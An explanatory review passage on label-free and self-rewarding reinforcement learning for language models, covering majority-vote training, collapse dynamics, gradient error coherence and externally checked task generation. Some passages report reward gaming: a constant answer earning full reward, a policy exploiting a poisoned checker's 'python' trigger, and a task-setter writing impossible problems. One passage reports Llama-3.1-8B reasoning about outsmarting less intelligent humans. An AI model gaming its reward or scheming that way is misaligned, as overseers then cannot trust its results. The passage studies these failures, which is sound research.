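Even when the majority answer is wrong, one of the other solutions may be right. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su et al., 2025) found that on DAPO, at least one of 64 solutions was right much more often than the majority vote was. The vote was especially unreliable when the winning answer had a small share. RESTRAIN therefore changes majority-vote training in three ways.

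- Every distinct answer serves as a possible label, with more weight on answers that appear more often.
- If no answer appears at least three times in 16 solutions, training makes all of them less probable.
- Problems on which the starting model often disagreed with itself have less influence. A frozen copy sets these weights once, so growing confidence can't increase them.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on mathematics and science. The last column below averages only the four mathematics tests.

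| Training | All six tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| TTRL | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Majority vote on easy problems | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Frozen majority votes | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| RESTRAIN without problem weights | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

TTRL improved the model at first, but accuracy collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN remained stable. Yu and colleagues emphasize that RESTRAIN finished only 0.4 points behind training on correct answers overall. In mathematics, the subject of the training problems, the gap was 2.9 points. RESTRAIN narrowed the overall gap by scoring higher on science questions, mainly on the science and technology part of MMLU, where it scored 80.9% against 73.7% for training on correct answers. The problem weights also helped only on the science tests.

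Using several answers as labels mattered most. Without it, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the starting model. Without the penalty for weak agreement, the average was 42.1%. On a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, RESTRAIN scored 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for training on correct answers. The near tie on Qwen therefore did not hold on this model.

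The method is sensitive to its settings. Accuracy dropped when the researchers raised the agreement threshold from three solutions to five, or when they doubled the penalty. A developer needs some labelled problems to choose these settings well, even though the training rewards use none.

In test-time training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 35.3% on three mathematics tests with TTRL and 41.4% with RESTRAIN.

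### Agreement along the way

Voting compares only the final answers of solutions. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could therefore earn full reward by answering 0 to every problem. Their method, CoVo, also takes into account the steps before the answer.

CoVo collects the different final answers a model gave to a problem. At each step of a solution, it measures how probable each answer is, given the text so far. Zhang and colleagues found that in correct solutions, the final answer tends to become the most probable one early and stay so, while in incorrect solutions the most probable answer tends to change more often and settle later.

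They turn this pattern into two measures. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and its own answer is the most probable at all of them except the third and fourth. Its consistency is 0.8. Its volatility is 0.3, because the formula numbers the steps from zero and the fourth step counts as 3.

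Solutions with the same final answer receive a shared reward. If $c_i$ and $v_i$ are the consistency and volatility of solution $i$ in a group of $G$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\left(\sum_i c_i\cos v_i\right)^2+\left(\sum_i c_i\sin v_i\right)^2}.$$

The method represents each solution as a vector with length $c_i$ and direction $v_i$, and the reward is the length of the average vector. Zhang and colleagues chose this over subtracting volatility from consistency because it is less sensitive to unusual solutions.

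The reward depends mostly on consistency, and less on volatility than the formula's description suggests. A group with one solution has a reward of exactly $c_1$, whatever its volatility. In larger groups, the reward falls only when the solutions differ in volatility, and since volatility lies between 0 and 1, the reduction can't exceed about 12%.

This part of the reward does not rule out a constant answer either. If every solution ends in 0, no step can favour a different answer, so consistency is perfect. CoVo adds a separate bonus for less probable reasoning steps to keep the solutions varied.

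On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% with CoVo and 51.8% with a standard method that used correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, higher than with two methods that used correct answers, and up from 65.4% before CoVo training with worked examples in the prompt. These scores show that CoVo can compete with labelled training on small models, but not how it behaves once a model begins to repeat one answer, the failure that motivated it.

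### Problems the model writes for itself

The experiments so far used existing problems, but in another group of methods a model also writes the problems, and majority voting supplies the labels. He and colleagues describe several of these methods, which differ mainly in how they treat the problem-writer. SeRL filters new problems as they arrive but doesn't reward the writer directly. R-Zero rewards the writer for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50% and penalises repetition. SQLM also favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and CPMobius bases the writer's reward on changes in the solver's performance.

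A target of 50% agreement gives the solver the most to learn from. When half the solutions match the vote, the variance of the rewards is 0.25, the highest possible. At 90% agreement it is 0.09, and at 100% it is zero, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

But disagreement also makes the labels less trustworthy. Yu and colleagues found that votes were right less often when the winning share was smaller, and Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by choosing problems with high agreement. R-Zero's reward instead favors problems with 50% agreement. As the solver improves, the problem-writer has to find harder problems to keep agreement that low, so the solver may keep training on doubtful labels even as it gets better.

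A split vote can also come from a badly written problem. If a problem leaves out a necessary figure, half the solutions might assume one value and half another. The solver's confidence would then be close to R-Zero's target, even though the problem has no correct answer. A penalty for repetition wouldn't detect this.

Drift is harder to measure in these loops because new problems come without an answer key. Researchers can still test the solver on public benchmarks, but they need a person, a program or another model to solve the problems independently to find out how many of its training labels are right.

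## When errors compound and when they cancel

Training a model on rewards it assigns itself has raised accuracy and then destroyed it, sometimes within a single run. A theory of both outcomes has to explain how much information the rewards contain and what happens when one network learns from thousands of flawed rewards at once.

### What judging adds to generating

In most of these loops, a model writes several responses, scores them and learns from those with high scores. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the scoring contributes. If $\hat u(x,y)$ is the judge's score for a response and $w$ turns scores into weights, the weighted responses have the distribution

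$$\pi^w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,w\big(\hat u(x,y)\big).$$

In the simplest version, $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 below it, so the judge acts as a filter. The generation-verification gap is the difference that the weighting makes to true quality $u$:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^w}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(x,y)].$$

Suppose a model gives right answers 40% of the time, and its judge keeps 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Right answers then make up 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.30), or 52%, of what remains, a gap of 12 points over the original 40%. If the judge instead keeps half of each, the remaining answers are still 40% right, so the gap is zero and training on them teaches the model nothing about which answers are correct. A judge that keeps wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative gap, and training on its choices lowers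 accuracy.

The judge has to recognize the mistakes made by the policy being trained. A model that judges its own outputs contributes nothing to the training loop if it overlooks its own errors, even if it finds most of the errors in other people's work.

If $J(\pi)$ is the average true quality of a policy's responses, one round of training satisfies

$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) \;\ge\; \text{gap} - \varepsilon_{\text{update}},$$

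where $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$ measures how imperfectly the new model reproduces the weighted responses.

Song and colleagues estimated the gap for pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 responses to each question. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were right 14% to 41% of the time, but their gaps stayed below one percentage point, probably because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer.

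On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, improved substantially by filtering their answers with their own judgments. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, but the smaller models apparently couldn't do even the easier task.

Different ways of asking a model to judge answers catch somewhat different mistakes. On grade-school mathematics, three judging methods each gave Qwen-2 72B a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

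When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. In the first round, two of the models improved by more than their gap because fine-tuning taught them the required answer format. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have attributed that extra gain to the models' judgment.

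These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which a gap appears have probably changed. The definition still explains why gains level off. It explains a collapse less well, because a gap of zero leaves average accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls only if the judge starts favouring wrong answers or if training on the selected responses makes the model's other answers worse.

### One prompt among many

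Majority voting makes the second possibility easy to study. In the original TTRL experiment, the most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems in a mathematics test before training and on 85.2% afterwards. By the sharpening theorem, training should make the model settle on whichever answer is most common at the start, even if it is wrong, so the figure would have stayed at 66.4%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against analyzing labels one at a time, because the effect of a wrong label depends on the other prompts in the batch. Each prompt contributes a gradient, which is a vector with one entry for each of the network's parameters. A training step applies the sum of these gradients, changing all the parameters at once.

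In their measurements, that effect was tiny. With batches of 64 or 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the prompts they analysed had a wrong majority answer. By a linear estimate, the whole batch's update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

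Training on majority votes can correct mistakes on problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult held-out problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Resampling from the unchanged model would have corrected about 7%.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the sum of the gradients when correct answers determine the rewards, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum when votes do. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

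$$G_{\text{vote}} = k\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage is $1-k$. A $k$ of 0.8 means the model takes 80% of the step it would have taken with correct labels, much as if the learning rate were lower. $E_\perp$ moves the model in a direction that training on correct labels would not. Its relative length, $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{true}}\|$, is the misdirection.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on error coherence, the degree to which errors on different prompts push the model in the same direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the $B$ prompts with wrong labels. The typical length of an error vector is $s_e$ and that of a true gradient is $s_g$. Their coherence, $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the true gradients, is the average alignment between the vectors of two different prompts, with 0 for no alignment and 1 for identical directions.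 Then

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Vectors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number, while the sum of vectors with a common component eventually grows in proportion to their number. If the true gradients have a common component and the errors don't, a larger batch makes the total error smaller relative to the total true gradient, however many labels are wrong.

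In a constructed example, 30% of the labels are wrong, the error vectors are as long as the true gradients, and the true gradients have a coherence of 0.022. The table gives the misdirection for three levels of error coherence.

| Prompts in the batch | Errors unrelated (0) | As coherent as the signal (0.022) | Five times as coherent (0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
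| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

When the errors are unrelated, the update from the largest batch is within about 3 degrees of the correct direction. When the errors are as coherent as the signal, the update stays about 17 degrees off, because misdirection can't fall below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.30 here. If the errors are more coherent than the signal, a bigger batch makes the direction worse.

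Wilson and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.022 for Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts with a correct majority. On prompts with a wrong majority, the true gradients had a coherence of 0.0066. The errors that voting introduced had a coherence of about 0.0004 in the first group and 0.0002 in the second, no higher than expected from a random reward. In actual batches, misdirection was 0.43 before training and 0.24 after 20 steps.

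### Random flips and a length rule

A natural training run can't show whether the number of errors or their coherence matters more, because both change together. Wilson and colleagues therefore started with correct labels and corrupted them in two ways. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward away from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

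They compared the resulting updates with the true one. Even two updates with correct labels differ if they come from different prompts, so a plain comparison would understate the agreement. The researchers split the prompts into halves and calculated

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ is the cosine between the corrupted update from one half and the true update from the other, and $Y$ and $Z$ are the corresponding cosines between two true updates and between two corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the two kinds of update point the same way on average. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

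The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same responses used for every reward.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error coherence | Agreement with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | below 0.001 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
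| Flips by length | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
| A reward model | not defined | 0.054 | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | not defined | 0.014 | −0.42 |

When 20.4% of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the update's direction intact, while the length rule removed nearly all of its agreement with the true direction. At about 31%, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the true direction. Wilson and colleagues found the same contrast in all five models they tested, and in each, majority voting agreed with the true direction to within about 0.01.

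The size and direction of the errors matter as well as their coherence. The reward model's errors were the most coherent in the table, yet its update pointed in almost the right direction. Errors that lie along the true update change its length but not its direction.

### Where the cancellation stops

These comparisons hold the model fixed, but a training run applies updates in sequence, and small errors can add up if they share a direction from step to step. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from steps 3 to 11 of a run and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, against 0.40 for the true gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had pointed in unrelated directions.

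Their training runs used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and lasted 26 steps. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse after hundreds of steps, so these runs may have ended too early to show this. Correct labels still led to a better model than votes. After 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 84.5% of the MATH-500 problems with correct labels and 77.2% with votes, up from 74.7% before training. The accuracy of single answers differed much less, rising 26 points with correct labels and 24 with votes. Voting mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably, while correct labels also made that answer right more often.

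Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap. The formula would predict this if misdirection within each step was already small. Wilson and colleagues don't identify the cause of the remaining difference.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for the collapse. In his simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one over the other are

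$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

$u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, while all problems share $v$. In a language model, $v$ could be a habit of ending in a particular number. Voting strengthens whichever answer currently leads on each problem. As $N$ grows, the signal for $u_i$ gets weaker because it comes only from problem $i$, but the signal for $v$ doesn't because it comes from every problem.

At first, half the problems favour the first answer and half the second, so their effects on $v$ cancel, as in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues. But this balance is unstable while the problems are undecided. If chance moves $v$ slightly towards the first answer, votes for it strengthen on some problems and votes for the second weaken on others, and both changes push $v$ further. With three samples per vote, this feedback works as long as the leading answer has less than about 79% of the probability.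 Once most problems pass that level, they resist the shared push.

A large training set delays certainty on each problem and so gives the shared habit longer to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the leading answer's probability, $F$ is the average push towards it, $F_0$ is the push at the start and $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and leading answers start at 62%, the critical number is about 490. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to about 120, while a starting probability of 70% raises it to about 1,900.

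This matches He and colleagues' finding that only the larger training sets led to collapse. Batch size matters little in Ding's model. A larger batch reduces the random disturbance that starts the process, but exponential growth soon offsets that reduction. Large batches can therefore keep each update accurate without preventing a collapse many steps later.

Ding tested the idea by training a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Measurements taken before training could rank runs by risk, but they predicted whether a run would collapse no better than a rule that always predicts collapse. No experiment has yet shown that the same mechanism ends training runs of full-sized language models.

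### From votes to judges

All these results concern problems with one final answer, where "the true gradient" has a clear meaning. Applying them to a judge of essays, advice or conversation is an extrapolation.

Some biases of model judges, such as a preference for length or markdown, apply to nearly every prompt, so the resulting errors should push the model in the same direction. Mistakes about particular facts probably cancel more often because the changes they reward have little in common. A judge that is wrong about 30% of pairs for unrelated reasons might therefore do less harm than one that is wrong about 10% because it prefers long answers.

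Evidence from training with outside checks supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency. In one experiment it describes, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the policy learned to use the word. When a trigger produced an error only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, because doing so brought too little advantage.

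Random errors aren't always harmless. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, a level that Qwen tolerated easily. The theory for random flips predicts only slower learning, so something about the model or its training set-up also matters.

Human labels can have coherent errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions shared by many raters can shift their choices in one direction across a whole class of prompts, and that more labels of the same kind won't remove the shift.

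Wilson and colleagues' closest evidence on open-ended answers is the reward model's agreement of 0.98, which they measured on mathematics, where the right answer was known. A direct test would score the same essays with a model judge and with a large panel of people, then compare the updates that the two sets of scores produce. This test would still measure coherence relative to the panel, including any bias its members share.

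### An early race between two answers

Averages over a batch don't show what happens to a particular question. On a hard question, a wrong answer may start with only a slightly higher probability than the right one, and a few random samples can decide which one training reinforces. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) derive the odds of each outcome in *The Race Is Decided Early!*

Their model starts with two leading answers that are nearly tied. At each step, the policy draws a small group of answers and reinforces the most common one. The leader wins more of these votes on average, but the runner-up may win several in a row by chance and take the lead. Soon one answer is far enough ahead to win almost every vote. The question then locks in, which they define as one answer reaching 95% probability.

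When training steps are small, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + b}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's starting probability to the runner-up's, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, $\sigma$ is the accumulated randomness of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

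The term $b$ appears because answers share parameters. As training makes the less likely answers rarer, it also lowers the probability of the leading answer more closely tied to them in the network. If every answer had its own parameter, $b$ would be zero.

If we ignore $b$, the runner-up has a 16% chance of winning when the lead equals one unit of noise, $\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise and lowers that chance to about 2%. A smaller step size therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but it doesn't make the right answer more likely to win when a wrong one starts ahead.

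To test the law, Hwang and colleagues selected 500 questions for each of three models from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. They trained each model on one question at a time until an option locked in. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the first choice was wrong and the second was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so training could have corrected those answers by moving the second choice into first place.

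Before training, they measured how the parameters connected the ten options and simulated each race from those measurements. They then compared the predictions of the simulation and the formula with the actual outcomes. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

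| Model | Simulation | Formula with $b$ | Formula without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

For the two small models, the formula without $b$ did about as well as a coin toss. The full formula nearly matched the simulation, and neither had any constants fitted to the outcomes. The researchers fixed the simulation's predictions before any training, which makes them stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. The comparison leaves out questions whose outcome was practically certain and questions where a third answer could overtake the top two.

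Questions also affect one another. The original leader won 68% of the time when 64 questions were trained together, but 83% when each was trained alone. A version of the simulation that included these effects had predicted 67% for training together.

The experiment used a simplified form of reasoning training, in which each answer was a single letter and there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula doesn't cover long solutions, where many different texts lead to the same final answer. The predicted probabilities were also better for ranking questions than as exact odds. Still, a developer could use such predictions to find the questions whose outcome is uncertain and reserve a limited number of human labels for them.

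### Forgetting a poor start

Under the lock-in law, the starting model is decisive. This is compatible with a theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the influence of a poor start fades exponentially over rounds of self-rewarding, because the theorem uses "poor" in a particular sense.

Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the whole response,

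$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

The model learns to prefer responses to which it already assigns high probability, without the judging prompt or score out of five used in the original self-rewarding experiment. Each round draws $n$ pairs of responses and fits a new policy, with a penalty for moving away from the previous one.

The theorem measures the starting model by its policy condition number,

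$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting model's most likely response to prompt $x$. If the most likely response always has a probability of 1%, $\kappa_0$ is 100. A model that gives a wrong response with 99% probability has a $\kappa_0$ of about 1.01, almost the best possible value. A poor start is therefore an uncertain one, whether or not its preferred responses are any good.

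After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,q^{\,T-1}}}\right), \qquad q = 1+\sqrt{nc}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its most likely response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal update and that the penalty is weak. It also requires a minimum confidence $c$, the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and a minimum lead $\gamma$ of that response over the next most likely one, on a logarithmic scale.

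The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, but it is never larger than the permanent term, $1/\sqrt{nc}$. This is because $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and an uncertain start makes $c$ small, which keeps the permanent term large. The bound as Fu and colleagues define it doesn't establish their conclusion that repeated training overcomes a weak start.

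For long responses, the bound may also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, so the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs, the permanent part of the bound is about $1.9/(\gamma\delta)$, before the omitted constants. Unless the lead $\gamma$ is large, this exceeds 1, which is more than any share of prompts can be.

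What the process converges to follows from the exact RLHF solution. With this reward and the previous policy as reference,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. For example, a wrong response might start at 50%, a right one at 30% and another wrong one at 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the first rises to 66%, 87% and then 98% over three rounds, while the right one falls to 24%, 11% and then 2%. The ideal process therefore converges to the starting model's mode, its most likely response. In practice, sampling errors could change which response leads, as in the race between two answers, but the reward would not favor a better response.

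Neither the reward nor the bound includes human preference. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and describe them as a stage of internal stabilization. Their later stage of efficient learning uses the same reward, so it includes no information about outside preferences either. Making the starting model's most likely responses more likely helps if those responses are usually good, but otherwise the theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in bad ones.

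The theory also assumes that every response has the same length, so it leaves out a failure that He and colleagues found in practice. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers.

As support, Fu and colleagues cite self-rewarding experiments in which performance improves quickly and then levels off. A shrinking generation-verification gap and ordinary sharpening would both produce this curve, so the curve can't show which explanation is right.

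## Checks from outside the loop

Correcting a model's wrong preferences takes information that the model can't change by becoming more confident. SGALM gets some of this information from real examples, but these don't show whether a new answer is correct. For some tasks, an interpreter, a source document, an algebra program or a group of people can provide that check.

### Programs that an interpreter can run

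Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to set programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input, and the output the program returns. The solver has to do one of three things:

- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that makes the program return a given output;
- write a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

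For the first two kinds of task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For the third, the model writes new inputs for an existing program. Python rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the solver's answers. If the solver finds a different input that produces the right output, the answer counts as correct.

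The task-setter's reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is zero when $s$ is 0 or 1. This favours tasks that the solver almost always fails, since a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved half the time earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues, however, say the reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

Running the programs avoids the wrong labels that majority voting can produce. A model that answers 1 to everything gets no reward unless the programs return 1. If it wrote only programs that return 1, the solver would always succeed and the task-setter would get no reward.

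Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8. The mathematics score alone rose from 27.5 to 38.4, although the model trained only on programming tasks. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.2 to 50.4, which Zhao and colleagues report as 1.8 points better than the best earlier model trained on problems that people had selected. That earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, however, and scored 48.6, which is 1.8 points higher than Absolute Zero scored from the same starting point.

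"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning stage. The coding skill that helped the stronger version came from pre-training on existing code.

None of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method) removed the interpreter, so they can't show how much of the gain came from execution. When the researchers trained only the solver and left task-setting to prompting, the average was still 45.4, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training the task-setter.

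The method works only for programs that always give the same output, and two test runs can miss some that vary. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss would pass half the time. The reward also depends only on correctness. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues occasionally found reasoning about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. Checking answers with an interpreter doesn't penalize such reasoning if the final answer is right, and they conclude that these systems still need oversight.

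### Answers taken from a hidden text

Most subjects have no interpreter to check answers, but many have reliable documents. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the text. The same model then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage, so the question-writer has information that the solver lacks. In R-Zero, both roles work from the same knowledge, and a vote supplies the answer. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% during training.

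The solver answers each question eight times. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the task-setter's reward is

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p) - 0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

This reward is 1 when half the answers are correct, 0.37 when one in eight is correct, and 0.04 when all or none are. Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, it favours moderate difficulty.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 640 steps using 20,000 documents, and its average score on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. In a comparison of training curves, the full method reached 43.9% and a version without documents reached 40.7%, so about 60% of the improvement remained without any outside text.

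The task-setter's reward mattered about as much as the documents did. Keeping the documents but replacing the reward above with Absolute Zero's also gave an average of 40.7%, and replacing it with R-Zero's gave 43.6%. The subject matter of the documents also affected the results, with mathematical documents alone giving the best mathematics scores and general documents alone giving the best general reasoning scores.

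The main SPICE results need independent replication. Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with other methods on four models and 11 tests. In 19 of the 44 comparisons, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to the decimal. Some of these ties are between AIME scores averaged over 32 runs, which should rarely match exactly. The pattern may reflect errors in the table.

A document is also a weaker check than an interpreter. A question counts as valid if a program can parse its format, and no separate check confirms that the answer follows from the passage. One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Late in training, the model turned it into a question about an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses from a slightly different distance. The model's answer was the Earth–Sun distance, which is approximately right because the geometry is nearly the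 same. With slightly different numbers, the model could have given an answer that is true in the passage but wrong for the question.

Generation can also take a lot of compute, since the model may make up to 1,024 attempts to get a valid question from one document. *WIST* (2026) applies the same idea to web documents and penalizes questions that fail a rule-based check. This check can detect a missing answer but probably can't detect a misreading of the document.

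Ordinary text can provide rewards even without written questions. "Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) describes a method that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of existing text. The supply of text is enormous, and nobody has to label it. But the reward measures agreement with the text, so the model is also rewarded for predicting false statements in it.

### Problems with a solution attached

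A task-setter that earns a reward whenever the solver fails has an easy way to succeed, which is to write impossible problems. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, required the task-setter to supply a solution $y^*$ with each problem $x$. Its reward is

$$R(x,y^*) = V(x,y^*)\,\big(1-\text{Acc}(x,y^*)\big),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the pair passes an outside check and 0 otherwise, and Acc is the solver's success rate.

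They tested this first on integrals, which are hard to find but easy to check. One generated problem was

$$\int \frac{\sin(\ln|x|)-\cos(\ln|x|)}{x^2}\,dx.$$

The solution is $-\sin(\ln|x|)/x$. SymPy, an algebra program, differentiates the proposed solution and compares the result with the function in the problem.

At the start, 30.6% of the generated pairs passed the check. The solver was right on 36.2% of the valid problems, so these earned the task-setter an average reward of about 0.64. Without the check, an impossible problem would have earned 1, and training would have pushed the task-setter towards writing more of them. With the check, the valid share rose to 65.2% after 50 steps and 75.5% after 200. The solver's success rate on valid problems rose slightly at first, then fell to 17.6% as the problems got harder.

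The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Base solved an integral in one attempt. The first two tests are the two levels of AntiderivBench, an existing benchmark, and the researchers compiled the third from textbooks and online sources.

| Training | AntiderivBench, competition | AntiderivBench, qualifier | Textbook and online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
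| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| With SymPy check, one round | 45.4% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| With SymPy check, three rounds | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

R-Zero lacks an outside check but also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The clearer evidence is how quickly valid problems became more common during training.

The gains shrank each round despite an exact check. The three rounds took about 500, 880 and 930 GPU-hours and added 20.0, 2.9 and 0.8 points to the solver's overall score. The check also didn't ensure variety, as the 249 valid problems from the first round contained only 102 different functions to integrate. The average expression nearly doubled in size over the three rounds, so some of the extra difficulty may have come from longer algebra.

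For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues used two language models as checkers: DeepSeek V3.2 while training the task-setter, and GPT-5.4 to screen the solver's problems. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.6%, only 1.4 points less. Both checkers are far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model being trained, so they are expensive to run, and part of the gain may come from their knowledge.

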